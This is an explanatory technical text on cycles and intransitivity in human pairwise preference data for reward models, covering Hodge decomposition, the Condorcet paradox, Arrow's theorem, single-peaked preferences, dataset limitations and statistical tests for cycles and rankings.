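When annotators have compared every pair of responses, triangles account for the whole cyclic component. Its squared size equals the sum of the squared triangle sums, divided by the number of responses.

When some pairs haven't been compared, checking triangles can miss a cycle, as in the earlier loop where 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1. If the log-odds are 1 each time, they sum to 4 around the loop. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of flow harmonic. They split the remainder into a local part made of triangles and a harmonic part that runs around gaps. If annotators now compare 1 with 3, they divide the loop into two triangles. The new comparison enters one triangle's sum with a plus sign and the other's with a minus sign, so the two sums add up to 4 whatever its result, and at least one of the triangles is inconsistent.

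Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017) warn in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* that harmonic cycles make a ranking depend on which comparisons are in the dataset. In the loop of four, deleting the one comparison a response loses makes that response the winner. They recommend choosing which pairs to compare so that triangles fill the loops.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that when the cyclic component is mostly local, we can trust the ranking of distant items but not of close ones. For example, diners might have circular preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. But this interpretation does not always hold. When annotators have compared every pair, the whole cyclic component counts as local, including any cycle that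 links the best response, a middling one and the worst. "Local" refers to the number of steps in the cycle, so we still have to check which triangles have large sums.

The graph can also be too sparse for the measure to be informative. If each response appears in only one comparison, as in a typical training dataset, the graph has no loops. Some set of scores then fits the flows perfectly, so the cyclic component is zero however inconsistent people's preferences are.

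### A large cyclic component without a majority cycle

The worked example has no majority cycle, since majorities rank the responses first, second, third. To see how this is possible, label any three responses so that l12 and l23 are at least zero, and write C for the triangle sum l12 + l23 − l13. Okahara and colleagues show that the three forms of stochastic transitivity are limits on C:

- the weak form requires C to be at most l12 + l23;
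- the moderate form requires C to be at most the larger of l12 and l23;
- the strong form requires C to be at most the smaller of l12 and l23.

The Bradley–Terry model requires C to be zero. In the example, C is 1.5, which is below the weak limit of 2 but above the moderate and strong limits of 1. C can be well above zero before majorities become circular.

With three responses, up to two thirds of the squared size can be cyclic without a majority cycle, and a majority cycle needs only slightly more than one third. So the dataset with the larger cyclic share may be the one that has a ranking:

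| Log-odds | Majority cycle? | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2: 1.0; 2 over 3: 1.0; 1 over 3: 0.1 | No | 60% |
| 1 over 2: 3.0; 2 over 3: 0.1; 3 over 1: 0.1 | Yes | 38% |
| Six foods: 3.0 between groups; 0.2 around a cycle in each group | Yes | 0.3% |

In the last row, diners choose a delicacy over fast food 95% of the time, but the 55% majorities within each group form a cycle, so no score can match every majority. Scores still account for 99.7% of the squared size, and a developer who only wants to avoid bad responses could use them without much worry. In the first row, a score can match every majority and so could pick the best response, but differences in score would poorly predict how strongly people prefer one response to another.

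The cyclic share also depends on the scale used for the flows. Jiang and colleagues analysed Netflix ratings of six films, comparing two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. The cyclic share was 77% when the flows were average differences in stars. It was 30% when they were the rate of preferring one film minus the rate of preferring the other. They also report 1.15 for a third scale, but a share cannot exceed 1, so the exact figures may not be reliable. A cyclic share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale, and shares from different datasets can be compared only if the scale is the same.

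### Separating cycles from noise

Small samples produce cyclic components by chance. With 20 comparisons per pair, the triangle sum of 1.5 in the worked example has a standard error of about 0.85, so it is less than two standard errors from zero. With 200 comparisons per pair, the standard error is 0.27, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for a sum of 1.5.

The problem gets worse with more responses. Ten responses form 45 pairs but have only nine independent score differences, which leaves 36 independent ways for the flows to be cyclic. If the flows were pure noise of equal size on every edge, on average about 80% of their squared size would be cyclic. Strang and colleagues say that filling in missing results at random also exaggerates intransitivity.

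Okahara and colleagues (2026) deal with noise by estimating the score part and the cyclic part together from the number of wins in each pair. Their Bayesian method starts with assumptions that pull each possible cyclic pattern towards zero unless the data strongly support it. It gives a range of plausible values for each part and a probability that each form of stochastic transitivity holds. In simulated data with ten items, 20 comparisons per pair and a cyclic component, its 95% intervals contained the true log-odds about 92% of the time, compared with 36% for a model with scores alone.

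They then applied it to dominance among animals, including a dataset of 10,693 fights among ten canaries, or almost 240 per pair. The estimated cyclic share is 43%, and the probability that even weak stochastic transitivity holds is practically zero. The cycles arise partly because males usually dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates in the breeding season. Sex and mating together account for 82% of the score part but only 34% of the cyclic part. Some of the rest may come from pooling fights over nine months, during which some relationships may have reversed. Cycles in annotators' choices are ambiguous in the same way, because they may come from preferences that change from day to day.

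The other dataset has 503 encounters among nine guanacos, about 14 per pair. The probability that a ranking exists is 63%. The method can give a partial ranking in such cases. Here it puts the only adult male at the bottom with some confidence and leaves most of the females unranked.

The method needs repeated comparisons of the same pairs, and ideally of every pair. If a pair has no data, its estimate comes entirely from the model's assumptions. The amount of computation also rises steeply as items are added, because the number of possible cyclic patterns grows roughly with the square of the number of items.

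Sparser data require stronger assumptions. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, assume that a few underlying traits explain most of the log-odds. Their accuracy guarantee holds even if the number of opponents each item faces grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of items. They estimate win rates directly, without separating out a cyclic part. In results from the video game *StarCraft II*, they estimate that over 70% of triples violate transitivity. Because they use the strong definition of transitivity, this figure alone doesn't show that the players have no ranking.

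### Finding where the conflicts are

A cyclic share describes the dataset as a whole, but the triangle sums can also show which pairs cause the inconsistency. In the Netflix example, Jiang and colleagues divided one third of each triangle sum by the score difference on each side. The result was larger than 1 in only two triangles, both times on the side between *Witness* and *October Sky*, where the cyclic flow was about four times the difference between the films' scores. Different ways of calculating the ranking put these two films in different orders. For harmonic cycles, which tend to spread over nearly every edge, Jiang and colleagues propose a related calculation to find a small set of conflicting comparisons, which a researcher could then check or remove.

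This locates conflicts between responses, but it can't show which annotators disagree with each other, because averaging the comparisons into one flow per pair discards the annotators' identities. *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (Sargsyan, 2026) proposes a method that can, using a sheaf, a mathematical structure that tracks whether local pieces of information agree where they overlap. Each point of the graph is now an annotator with a ranking of the items they have seen. An edge joins two annotators who share items, and the method marks the edge if they rank those items differently.

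Suppose one annotator ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above D, and a third ranks C above D above A. The first two both rank B above C, and the last two both rank C above D. The method marks only the edge between the first and third annotators, who rank A and C in opposite orders.

Checking annotators two at a time can miss conflicts among three or more. If one annotator has only ranked A above B, another B above C, and another C above A, no two of them can disagree, because each pair has only one item in common. But no single ranking fits all three. Sargsyan merges the annotators by drawing an arrow for every preference that any of them holds, then looks for a loop of arrows. A common ranking exists if and only if there is no loop. This check takes about a millisecond for five annotators and 12 items.

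The method doesn't need numbers or a choice of scale, but it needs a ranking without cycles from each annotator, so it can't detect annotators whose own preferences are circular. Sargsyan has tested it only on simulated and constructed rankings. It is also very strict for matters of taste. If two annotators rank A above B above C and a third ranks B above A above C, the method reports two conflicts, although the majority preference is consistent. It seems better suited to questions with a correct answer, where a disagreement means somebody has made a mistake.

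Xu and colleagues' version of the Hodge decomposition records which annotator made each judgment. It separates disagreement between annotators about the same pair from cycles across several pairs, and it separates both from position bias, such as a habit of choosing whichever response comes first. Measuring that bias for each pair requires the same annotator to judge the same two responses in both orders.

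## When transitive people form a coherent group

In the Condorcet paradox, described earlier, three consistent rankings combine into a cycle. With one annotator for each ranking, the votes are:

| Annotator's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

The Marquis de Condorcet published this example in 1785. Each annotator has a favourite, but the group doesn't. Whichever response a developer picks, two of the three annotators prefer the same alternative.

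*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats accuracy, speed and brevity as voters that rank language models. On a set of formal logic questions, GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. These are the three rankings in the table, so the majority result is a cycle in which GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of the three measurements.

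The pooled cycle comes from a cyclic component in each annotator's ranking, even though no annotator's preferences form a cycle. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) works through the same example by counting each win as +1 and each loss as −1. The best-fitting scores for the ranking A, B, C are then 2/3, 0 and −2/3. These scores predict a bigger margin for A over C than for A over B, but a ranking gives every win the same margin of 1. The mismatch leaves a remainder of 1/3 in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A. The other two rankings leave the same remainder. Each response comes first, second and third once, so averaging the three annotators cancels their scores. Only the remainder is left, so the pooled comparisons are entirely cyclic.

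### Counting the cycles

Suppose three annotators independently rank three options, and each is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings. Of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely cases, 12 (about 5.6%) produce a cycle in the majority preference.

For three annotators to produce the majority loop A over B, B over C, C over A, each step needs at least two votes, or six in total. A transitive annotator can agree with at most two of the three steps, so every annotator must agree with exactly two, and each must reject a different one. Only the three rankings in the table agree with two steps, and each rejects a different step, so the annotators must hold one each. There are six ways to assign the rankings, and the loop in the opposite direction adds another six, which makes 12 cases out of 216, or 5.6%.

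The figure rises slightly towards 8.8% with more annotators, still well below the 25% for coin flips. Transitivity makes cycles rarer because someone who prefers A to B and B to C can't also vote for C over A. The result also depends on what we treat as equally likely. Liu and colleagues ran a simulation that treated every possible division of a population among the six rankings as equally likely, and about 6% of the divisions were cyclic.

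### What a cycle needs

Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, because each contains more than half of the group. So if one majority prefers A to B and another prefers B to C, somebody belongs to both and ranks A over B over C. If a third majority prefers C to A, the same argument shows that somebody ranks B over C over A and somebody ranks C over A over B. A three-way cycle therefore requires all three rankings, however large the group, and can't occur if any one of them is missing.

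Any two of these rankings disagree about two of the three pairs. If no two annotators disagree about more than one pair, there can't be a cycle, so near-agreement is enough to make the group coherent.

#### Single-peaked preferences

Annotators can also disagree a great deal without producing a cycle if their preferences are single-peaked, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the responses can be arranged in one order, the same for all annotators, such that each annotator has a favourite and likes responses less the further they lie from it on either side.

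Length is one example. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the three responses are a sentence, a paragraph and an essay. An annotator who wants brevity ranks them in that order, and one who wants detail ranks them in reverse. An annotator who likes the paragraph best may put either of the others second. These annotators can't produce a cycle, because a cycle needs each response to be ranked last by somebody, and none of them ranks the paragraph last. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, suggests checking that the rankings in the Condorcet paradox aren't single-peaked along any other line either. They aren't, because whichever response we put in the middle, one of the three annotators in the paradox ranks it last.

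With an odd number of annotators, we can also say which response wins. Suppose five annotators have ideal lengths of 50, 100, 150, 300 and 800 words, and there is one response of each length. The 150-word response beats any longer one because the three annotators with ideals of 150 words or less prefer it. It also beats any shorter one because the three with ideals of 150 words or more prefer it. If we set the winner aside and repeat the argument with the remaining responses, we get a complete ranking with no cycle.

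A group's majority ranking may differ from the ranking of every member. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives an example with four options, which could be responses ordered from shortest (A) to longest (D). Three annotators rank them A B C D, B C D A, and C B A D. All three rankings are single-peaked, and the majority ranking is B C A D, which none of the annotators gave. So a reward score can match the majority on every pair of responses and still differ from each annotator on at least one pair.

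With an even number of annotators, ties can conflict with a majority. If two annotators rank B over A over C and two rank C over B over A, all four prefer B to A, but C ties with both. A single score can't represent both ties and the preference for B over A, but it can still match every strict majority.

Single-peakedness is a demanding condition. An annotator who likes both one-line answers and full explanations but ranks a paragraph-length answer last violates it on length alone. Responses also differ in accuracy and tone, so there may be no single line along which everyone's preferences are single-peaked. In Gordienko and colleagues' measurements, rankings were single-peaked in 99.98% of cases when the voters were three measures of accuracy, but in only 40% when the voters were accuracy, speed and brevity. Majorities were still transitive in 81% of the accuracy, speed and brevity cases,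 so rankings often produce a transitive majority even when they are not single-peaked.

#### Value restriction

Amartya Sen found a broader condition in 1966, called value restriction. It holds if, for any three responses, all the annotators agree that a particular one is not the best, or that it is not the worst, or that it is not in the middle. A cycle needs three rankings that together put every response in every position, so this agreement rules out at least one of them.

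Single-peaked preferences are a case of "not the worst", since nobody ranks the paragraph last. "Not the best" could apply when one of three responses contains an obvious factual error. Annotators may disagree about whether the response with the error is better than a rude but correct one, but nobody ranks it first.

Refusals illustrate the "not in the middle" condition. Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and the responses are a friendly explanation, a terse explanation and a refusal. Annotators who think the request is dangerous rank the refusal first, and the others rank it last. Within each camp, some people prefer the friendly explanation and some prefer the terse one. These preferences aren't single-peaked along any line, because each response may be last for somebody. But the same people prefer the refusal to each explanation, so it either beats both or loses to both, and the group's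 preferences can't form a cycle.

As stated, the condition is easy to break and hard to verify. Among a thousand annotators, one with unusual preferences could break it without changing any majority. The condition is more useful for explaining why a group has no cycles than for deciding whether it has any, since we can check for cycles directly from the majorities.

### What Arrow's theorem adds

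Majority voting isn't the only way to combine rankings, so a different rule might seem to offer a way out. Arrow's theorem concerns all such rules at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a rule that turns people's rankings into a group ranking:

- it works for every possible combination of individual rankings;
- it always gives a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle;
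- it ranks A above B if everybody prefers A to B;
- there is nobody whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows;
- its order of A and B depends only on how people order A and B.

With at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting can give a cycle. Ranking responses by Borda score, their average rate of winning, never gives a cycle, but it breaks the last condition. In the Condorcet paradox, the annotators' rankings are A B C, B C A and C A B, and all three responses have the same Borda score. Suppose the first annotator switches to B A C and the other two don't change their rankings. Every annotator has the same preference between A and C as before, but C now has a higher Borda score than A because the first annotator moved B. A reward model always puts responses in some order, so the theorem applies to it too.

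Arrow's theorem concerns rules chosen before anyone has collected the preferences, so it doesn't imply that any particular dataset is inconsistent. If every annotator ranks A over B over C, the majority does too, and its ranking is consistent.

Two of the conditions make little sense for a single dataset. The last one requires comparing what a rule does with two different sets of rankings. The other rules out dictators, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Aanund Hylland's point that a person who agrees with the group about everything in a single case may simply have been on the winning side each time.

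A developer may also know enough about the annotators to drop the requirement that the rule handle every combination of preferences. In the encyclopedia's example, a rule for selfish people dividing a pie needn't handle people who want a smaller slice. Likewise, if an odd number of annotators have single-peaked preferences about length, majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to expect a method that works for every possible group of annotators, but it isn't evidence of how often the problem arises in real groups.

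### How likely is a cycle?

Liu and colleagues address that question with two models of how annotators rank responses. In the simpler one, each annotator independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Liu and colleagues prove that under this model, with at least three annotators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

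The proof for three annotators divides the responses into separate groups of three. Each group has a cycle with probability 12/216, or 1/18, independently of the others. With n responses, the chance that no group has a cycle is therefore (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋. So the chance of a cycle is at least 43% with 30 responses and at least 89% with 120. The true chance is higher, because triples that mix responses from different groups can also form cycles.

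Four transitive annotators cannot form a three-way cycle by strict majority. Each of the cycle's three preferences would need three votes, or nine in total, but each annotator can support at most two of them, which gives at most eight votes. The annotators can still form a four-way cycle if they rank four responses 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123. Three of the four annotators then prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1, while the other two pairs are tied. Liu and colleagues use groups of four responses in this case, and each group has at least a 1 in 2,304 chance of a cycle.

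Their other model, a Luce model, lets some responses be better than others. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator ranks the responses from the top down, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights all lie between two fixed positive limits, the chance of a cycle still approaches 100% exponentially.

"Exponentially" can still mean slowly. For three annotators, or five or more, the proof guarantees each group of three responses a cycle probability of at least

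(1 / (6R²))^m

where m is the number of annotators and R is the ratio of the highest allowed weight to the lowest. With three annotators and R = 10, this is one in 216 million. The guarantee wouldn't reach a 50% chance of a cycle until there were about 450 million responses. The true chance is usually much greater, but the theorem doesn't tell us how much greater.

### What the theorems assume

#### A small panel from a consistent population

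In the Luce model, the probability that an annotator ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of A's and B's weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each score equal to the logarithm of the weight. So a single score represents the population perfectly, and the cycles appear only because a fixed, possibly small, number of annotators is used in place of the whole population.

Suppose responses A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1. In the population, 67% prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C and 80% prefer A to C. Three annotators drawn from this population have a 2.5% chance of forming a cycle. With 101 annotators, the chance is below 0.1%. In the theorem, the number of annotators stays fixed while the number of responses keeps growing, so the panel has more chances to get some comparisons wrong.

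Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences accurately. This follows if the goal is to match the majority preference of a particular panel on every comparison. But if the goal is to represent the population from which the panel was sampled, these cycles are sampling noise, which reflects the panel's small size more than human disagreement and would shrink with more annotators.

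#### Independent rankings

Real annotators share instructions, a culture and knowledge of the same facts. A shared tendency towards one ranking makes cycles rarer, while factions can make them more common. Three equal factions with the rankings from the Condorcet paradox would guarantee a cycle. Evidence from AI outputs leans towards shared tendencies. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, cycles were no more common than random rankings would predict. Gordienko and colleagues' measurements also agree more than chance, with transitive majorities in 94% of cases across 83 sets of models, compared with 67% for random rankings.

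Liu and colleagues relax this assumption for a related result about Condorcet winners, which are responses that a majority prefers to each of the others. The chance that one exists still falls to zero if fewer than half of the annotators have arbitrary rankings, even coordinated ones, as long as the rest draw theirs independently from the Luce model.

#### Bounded differences in quality

The limits on the weights give the worst response some minimum chance of beating the best, which is unrealistic if the responses include gibberish or replies in the wrong language. But cycles still appear without the limits, provided that the number of responses of similar quality keeps growing. The theorem then applies to those responses alone, and any cycle among them is also a cycle in the full set.

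#### Many responses to one prompt

Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, which can't form a cycle. With three annotators and four responses, random rankings produce a cycle between 5.6% and 22% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few responses. But an AI model can write an unlimited number of responses to a prompt, and the reward model has to score any of them. The limit of many responses is therefore closer to the conditions in which a reward model may be used than to the data it was trained on.

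#### One cycle anywhere

The theorems count a set of majorities as a failure if even one of its thousands of triples forms a cycle. The same data can therefore look very good or very bad, depending on whether the measure is the share of transitive cases or the presence of any cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found that majorities were transitive in 94% of cases, but when they searched all the models and combinations of measurements for a cycle, they found at least one in 51 of 57 subjects.

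A developer who wants the best response may not care about a cycle among mediocre ones. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth, the Condorcet winner, beats them all. They prove that a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, but much more slowly than the absence of cycles does. With three annotators, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses cut it to about a tenth.

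Even this result partly reflects the small panel. If 90% of people prefer one response to each of 100 rivals, no rival beats it in the population. But a majority of a three-person panel will prefer any given rival 2.8% of the time, so on average about three rivals will beat the favourite.

### When different people judge different pairs

In the cases so far, the same annotators judged every pair. When different annotators judge different pairs, the pooled comparisons can contain a cycle that isn't present in any individual's preferences or in those of the group as a whole.

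Suppose 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank C over B over A. If everyone judges every pair, the majority ranks A over B over C. Now suppose the larger group judges A against B and B against C, and the smaller group judges C against A:

| Pair | Judged by | Result in the data | Result if everyone judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Larger group | A wins 100% | A wins 60% |
| B and C | Larger group | B wins 100% | B wins 60% |
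| C and A | Smaller group | C wins 100% | A wins 60% |

The data contain a unanimous cycle, although no annotator has circular preferences. The cycle could be mistaken for proof that some do, because the three majorities in a cycle can't all exceed two thirds when the same transitive people judge every pair.

The separation doesn't have to be complete. C beats A in the data whenever the larger group makes up less than half of the people judging that pair. If its share is 60% for two pairs and 49% for the third, there is a cycle. This could easily happen if a company sends technical comparisons to specialists, or if annotators can skip pairs they find difficult.

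Assigning annotators at random removes the bias, but small panels can still produce cycles. If the same three annotators judge all the pairs, these two opposite rankings can never produce a cycle. If a new random panel of three judges each pair, a cycle appears 23% of the time, because the smaller group sometimes has the majority on one panel and not on another. With 101 annotators per pair, the figure falls to about 2%. If the assignment is skewed, more comparisons only make the wrong majority more certain.

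Assigning comparisons unevenly among annotators can hide a cycle as well as create one. If the people in the Condorcet paradox who rank A over B over C make most of the comparisons between A and C, A will beat C in the data and the cycle will disappear. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the scores fitted in the Condorcet paradox depend on how the developer samples the comparisons. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, says that a response's effective Borda score depends on who annotates which pairs. A cycle in pooled data may therefore come from how a company assigns comparisons, even if the annotators' preferences would fit a single score perfectly.

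## What data could refute a claim of consistency

Data can refute the claim that a particular group's comparisons of given responses in a given setting meet the condition of a theorem from the earlier sections, but not the theorem itself.

Researchers need to fix the people, the responses and the setting before they collect the data. Otherwise they can explain away any cycle by saying that the context changed between comparisons, as Jane's did when she chose restaurants. Transitive triples support a claim of consistency, but even a thousand of them don't rule out a cycle in the next triple.

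The conditions are about probabilities, which a dataset's counts can only estimate, so "reliably" in the table below means by more than chance would plausibly explain. The three forms of stochastic transitivity use the earlier labelling, with p12 and p23 at least 0.5.

| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| No Condorcet cycle | A loop in which every majority is reliably above half |
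| Weak stochastic transitivity | p13 reliably below 0.5, with p12 and p23 reliably above it |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | p13 reliably below both p12 and p23 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | p13 reliably below the larger of p12 and p23 |
| One curve for all score differences | p12 reliably above p34, but p13 reliably below p24, as with the four cars |
| Product condition | Log-odds around a triangle that reliably sum to something other than zero |
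| Mixture of orderings | p12 + p23 − p13 reliably above 1 |
| Context independence | A pair's win rate reliably changes when only the order, the other options or the wording changes |
| One annotator's preferences are transitive | The annotator repeats the same circular answers more often than slips can explain |

In theory, a majority that conflicts with exact ties would also refute weak stochastic transitivity, but no finite sample can prove that a tie is exact.

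The table omits completeness because most preference data can't test it. *Extracting preference relations from data* points out that a forced choice makes the data complete by construction.

### Datasets that cannot show a cycle

Some large preference datasets would contain no cycles even if the people behind them had circular preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines three sources into 1.3 million human preferences between answers to about 300,000 questions. One source is 33,000 conversations from the voting website Chatbot Arena. Each conversation has only two answers to compare, so these votes can't reveal a cycle.

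The largest source, SHP-2, has 4.8 million responses from Reddit and Stack Exchange, but nobody compared them in pairs. SHP-2 infers preferences from votes, counting a comment as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. These preferences can't be circular, because if A is later and higher-scoring than B, and B is later and higher-scoring than C, then A is also later and higher-scoring than C. The absence of cycles follows from this rule, so it isn't evidence that readers' preferences are consistent.

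Jahan and colleagues tested transitivity, but on AI judges rather than the human labels. They note that such a test needs at least three answers to a question, but that three are not always enough. If B beats both A and C, the three results can't form a cycle, whichever of A and C wins. The rate of cycles that researchers report therefore depends on whether they count such triples. If coin flips decided every comparison, 25% of all triples would form cycles, but the rate would be 50% if we excluded triples in which B won or lost both of its comparisons.

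Rankings have a similar limitation. An annotator who ranks several responses can't express a cycle, since every list has a top and a bottom. The image dataset ImageReward contains rankings of four to nine images per prompt, and its public version doesn't identify the annotators. The Sushi dataset, which contains people's rankings of types of sushi, could reveal a Condorcet cycle in the majority preference but never a cycle in one person's preferences.

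Numerical ratings can't record a cycle in one person's preferences either, and they may not match what the same people would choose in direct comparisons. Rastogi and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in real data between direct comparisons and comparisons derived from ratings. So even a perfectly consistent set of ratings is weak evidence about how annotators choose in direct comparisons.

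*TASTE* comes much closer to providing the data needed for a test. Five known designers judged all six pairs among four images for each prompt, and a second group of five did the same for other criteria. Across nine criteria with 80 prompts each, this gives 3,600 sets of six comparisons, which contain 14,400 triples. None of the triples in the released data is circular.

That result has fewer circular triples than even rare mistakes would be expected to produce. Suppose each designer has a strict ranking but picks the wrong image in a fraction e of comparisons, at random. A triple is then circular with probability e(1 − e), so mistakes in 1% of comparisons would have produced about 140 circular triples. The procedure may explain the difference, because designers kept choosing "until their ranking was settled". If the software skipped pairs whose result already followed from earlier answers,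 or let designers revise their choices, it would have removed the cycles that a researcher wants to count.

| What people do | Example | Can it show one person's cycle? | Can it show a majority cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between the only two answers to a question | Chatbot Arena | No | Not among answers, only among models |
| Vote on comments, with preferences inferred from the totals | SHP-2 | No | No |
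| Rank several options | Sushi | No | Yes, if many people rank the same options |
| Compare every pair | TASTE | Yes, if the software doesn't force a ranking | Yes |

The number of labels per pair matters too. In the training part of the image dataset HPSv2, one annotator judged each comparison. A single label can't show whether most people would agree with it, or whether the same annotator would give it again.

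### Why raw cycles prove little

A dataset that can contain cycles usually does, whether or not the underlying preferences are circular. If we label each pair among three items by coin flip, the labels form a cycle a quarter of the time. Clear preferences can also produce cycles. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with win rates of 0.70 for A over B, 0.70 for B over C and 0.845 for A over C. If we draw one label for each pair, the labels form a cycle about 15% of the time.

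*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 won more than half of its votes against every other selected model in the Chatbot Arena data, which makes it a Condorcet winner. Among weaker models, it reports that the raw win rates between RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy violate weak stochastic transitivity, but it doesn't test whether those rates differ reliably from 50%. Sampling noise could easily produce a cycle among models of similar quality. Even a reliable cycle among models wouldn't show that any three answers to one question form a cycle, because each model's results are averaged over different questions.

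Counting more triples doesn't solve the problem, because noise and strong circular preferences can produce the same share of circular triples. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes a population of items split into three groups: rock, paper and scissors. Items in the same group are evenly matched, and the rules of rock-paper-scissors always decide the winner between items from different groups. Two ninths of randomly chosen triples have one item from each group and are always circular. One ninth come from a single group and are circular a quarter of the time. The rest are never circular. Overall, 25% of triples are circular, the same share as if coin flips decided every comparison.

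Chatterjee and Bhattacharya show how to put a confidence interval around Kendall's measure when each pair has one result. The classical formula for the measure's sampling error assumes that each result is a coin flip, and with many items an interval based on it can be far too narrow. But their interval still doesn't separate noise from circularity. Okahara and colleagues add that the number of circular triples needn't rise as preferences move further from a transitive pattern.

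#### The direction of the cycles

The direction in which labels go round a triangle is more informative than the number of cycles. If the three labels are independent, the ratio of the probabilities of the two directions equals the product of the odds around the triangle, which is 1 under the product condition. With win rates of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.845, for example, each direction has a probability of 7.6%. The Bradley–Terry model therefore allows many cycles, but both directions must be equally likely.

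The triple (0.7, 0.6, 0.65) has a ranking but fails the product condition. The chance of a cycle is 14.7% in the first direction and 7.8% in the other. Suppose researchers collect 400 sets of three labels and find 59 cycles in the first direction and 31 in the other, close to the expected numbers. If both directions were equally likely, at least 59 of the 90 cycles would be in the first direction only about 0.2% of the time. The data would refute the Bradley–Terry model, even though the majorities contain no cycle.

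The researchers must choose the direction of the cycle in advance. They might predict, for example, that accuracy decides between A and B, tone between B and C, and length between C and A. If they choose the more common direction after seeing the results, they double the chance of a false alarm. Pooling many triples with arbitrary labels also fails, because swapping the names of two responses reverses the direction. Random names therefore make both directions equally common on average, even when the preferences are as cyclic as rock-paper-scissors.

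### Establishing a cycle

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers reject if the data would be very unlikely under it. Failing to reject it doesn't show that it is true. Researchers should therefore use the null hypothesis that there is no cycle if they want to establish a cycle, and that there is no ranking if they want to establish a ranking.

The simplest test for a cycle requires every majority in it to be significant. Suppose researchers name one cycle in advance, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and collect 100 comparisons of each pair. If A and B were equally preferred, A would win 60 or more of their 100 comparisons only 2.8% of the time, and the same holds for the other two pairs. If all three majorities are 60 to 40 in the predicted direction, each is significant at the 5% level, and together they establish the cycle at the 5% level.

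Testing three pairs requires no extra correction. If the cycle isn't real, at least one of its three majorities isn't real, and that pair has at most a 2.8% chance of passing. This argument doesn't require the pairs to be independent, so the same annotators can judge all three, but different people's answers about each pair must be independent.

One significant majority doesn't establish a cycle, however large it is. If A beats B by 90 to 10, B beats C by 90 to 10, and C beats A by 52 to 48, the raw majorities form a cycle, but the last result could easily be chance. The data would still be strong evidence against a mixture of orderings, because with p12 = 0.9, p23 = 0.9 and p13 = 0.48, the left side of the triangle inequality is 1.32, above the limit of 1.

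The test needs a lot of data to find moderate cycles. If the true majorities are all 60%, it detects the cycle only about 24% of the time with an independent sample of 100 comparisons for each pair, about 64% with 200, and about 90% with 300. So a study with 100 comparisons per pair could easily miss a real cycle, and not finding a significant cycle would be a poor reason to conclude that a ranking exists.

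Searching many triples for a cycle requires a stricter threshold. Ten responses form 120 triples, so the simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by 120. Each majority in a cycle then needs at least 68 wins out of 100 comparisons. With 300 comparisons per pair, 180 wins (again 60%) are enough.

An older approach in psychology reduces each person's choices to one number. For example, Kalenscher and colleagues used an "index of intransitivity" to identify people with intransitive preferences in a neuroscience experiment. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, object that no quantitative model of choice supports this index. They reclassified the participants by testing the data against weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of orderings. The advantage is that each label then corresponds to a specific hypothesis that the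 data could contradict.

### Establishing a ranking

The test in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) works in the opposite direction. Its null hypothesis is that weak stochastic transitivity fails, so rejecting it gives positive evidence that a ranking exists.

The test measures how hard it would be to reconcile the data with a failure of transitivity. For a pair with an observed win rate x after n comparisons, the evidence against an even split is

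D(x) = 2n × [x log(2x) + (1 − x) log(2 − 2x)]

Suppose the majorities rank 1 over 2 over 3. We could turn this ranking into a cycle either by reversing the majority between 1 and 3 or by reversing both of the others. The test statistic T is the smaller of D13 and D12 + D23. With more than three responses, T is the smallest such value over all the triples, because a single intransitive triple is enough to make weak stochastic transitivity fail.

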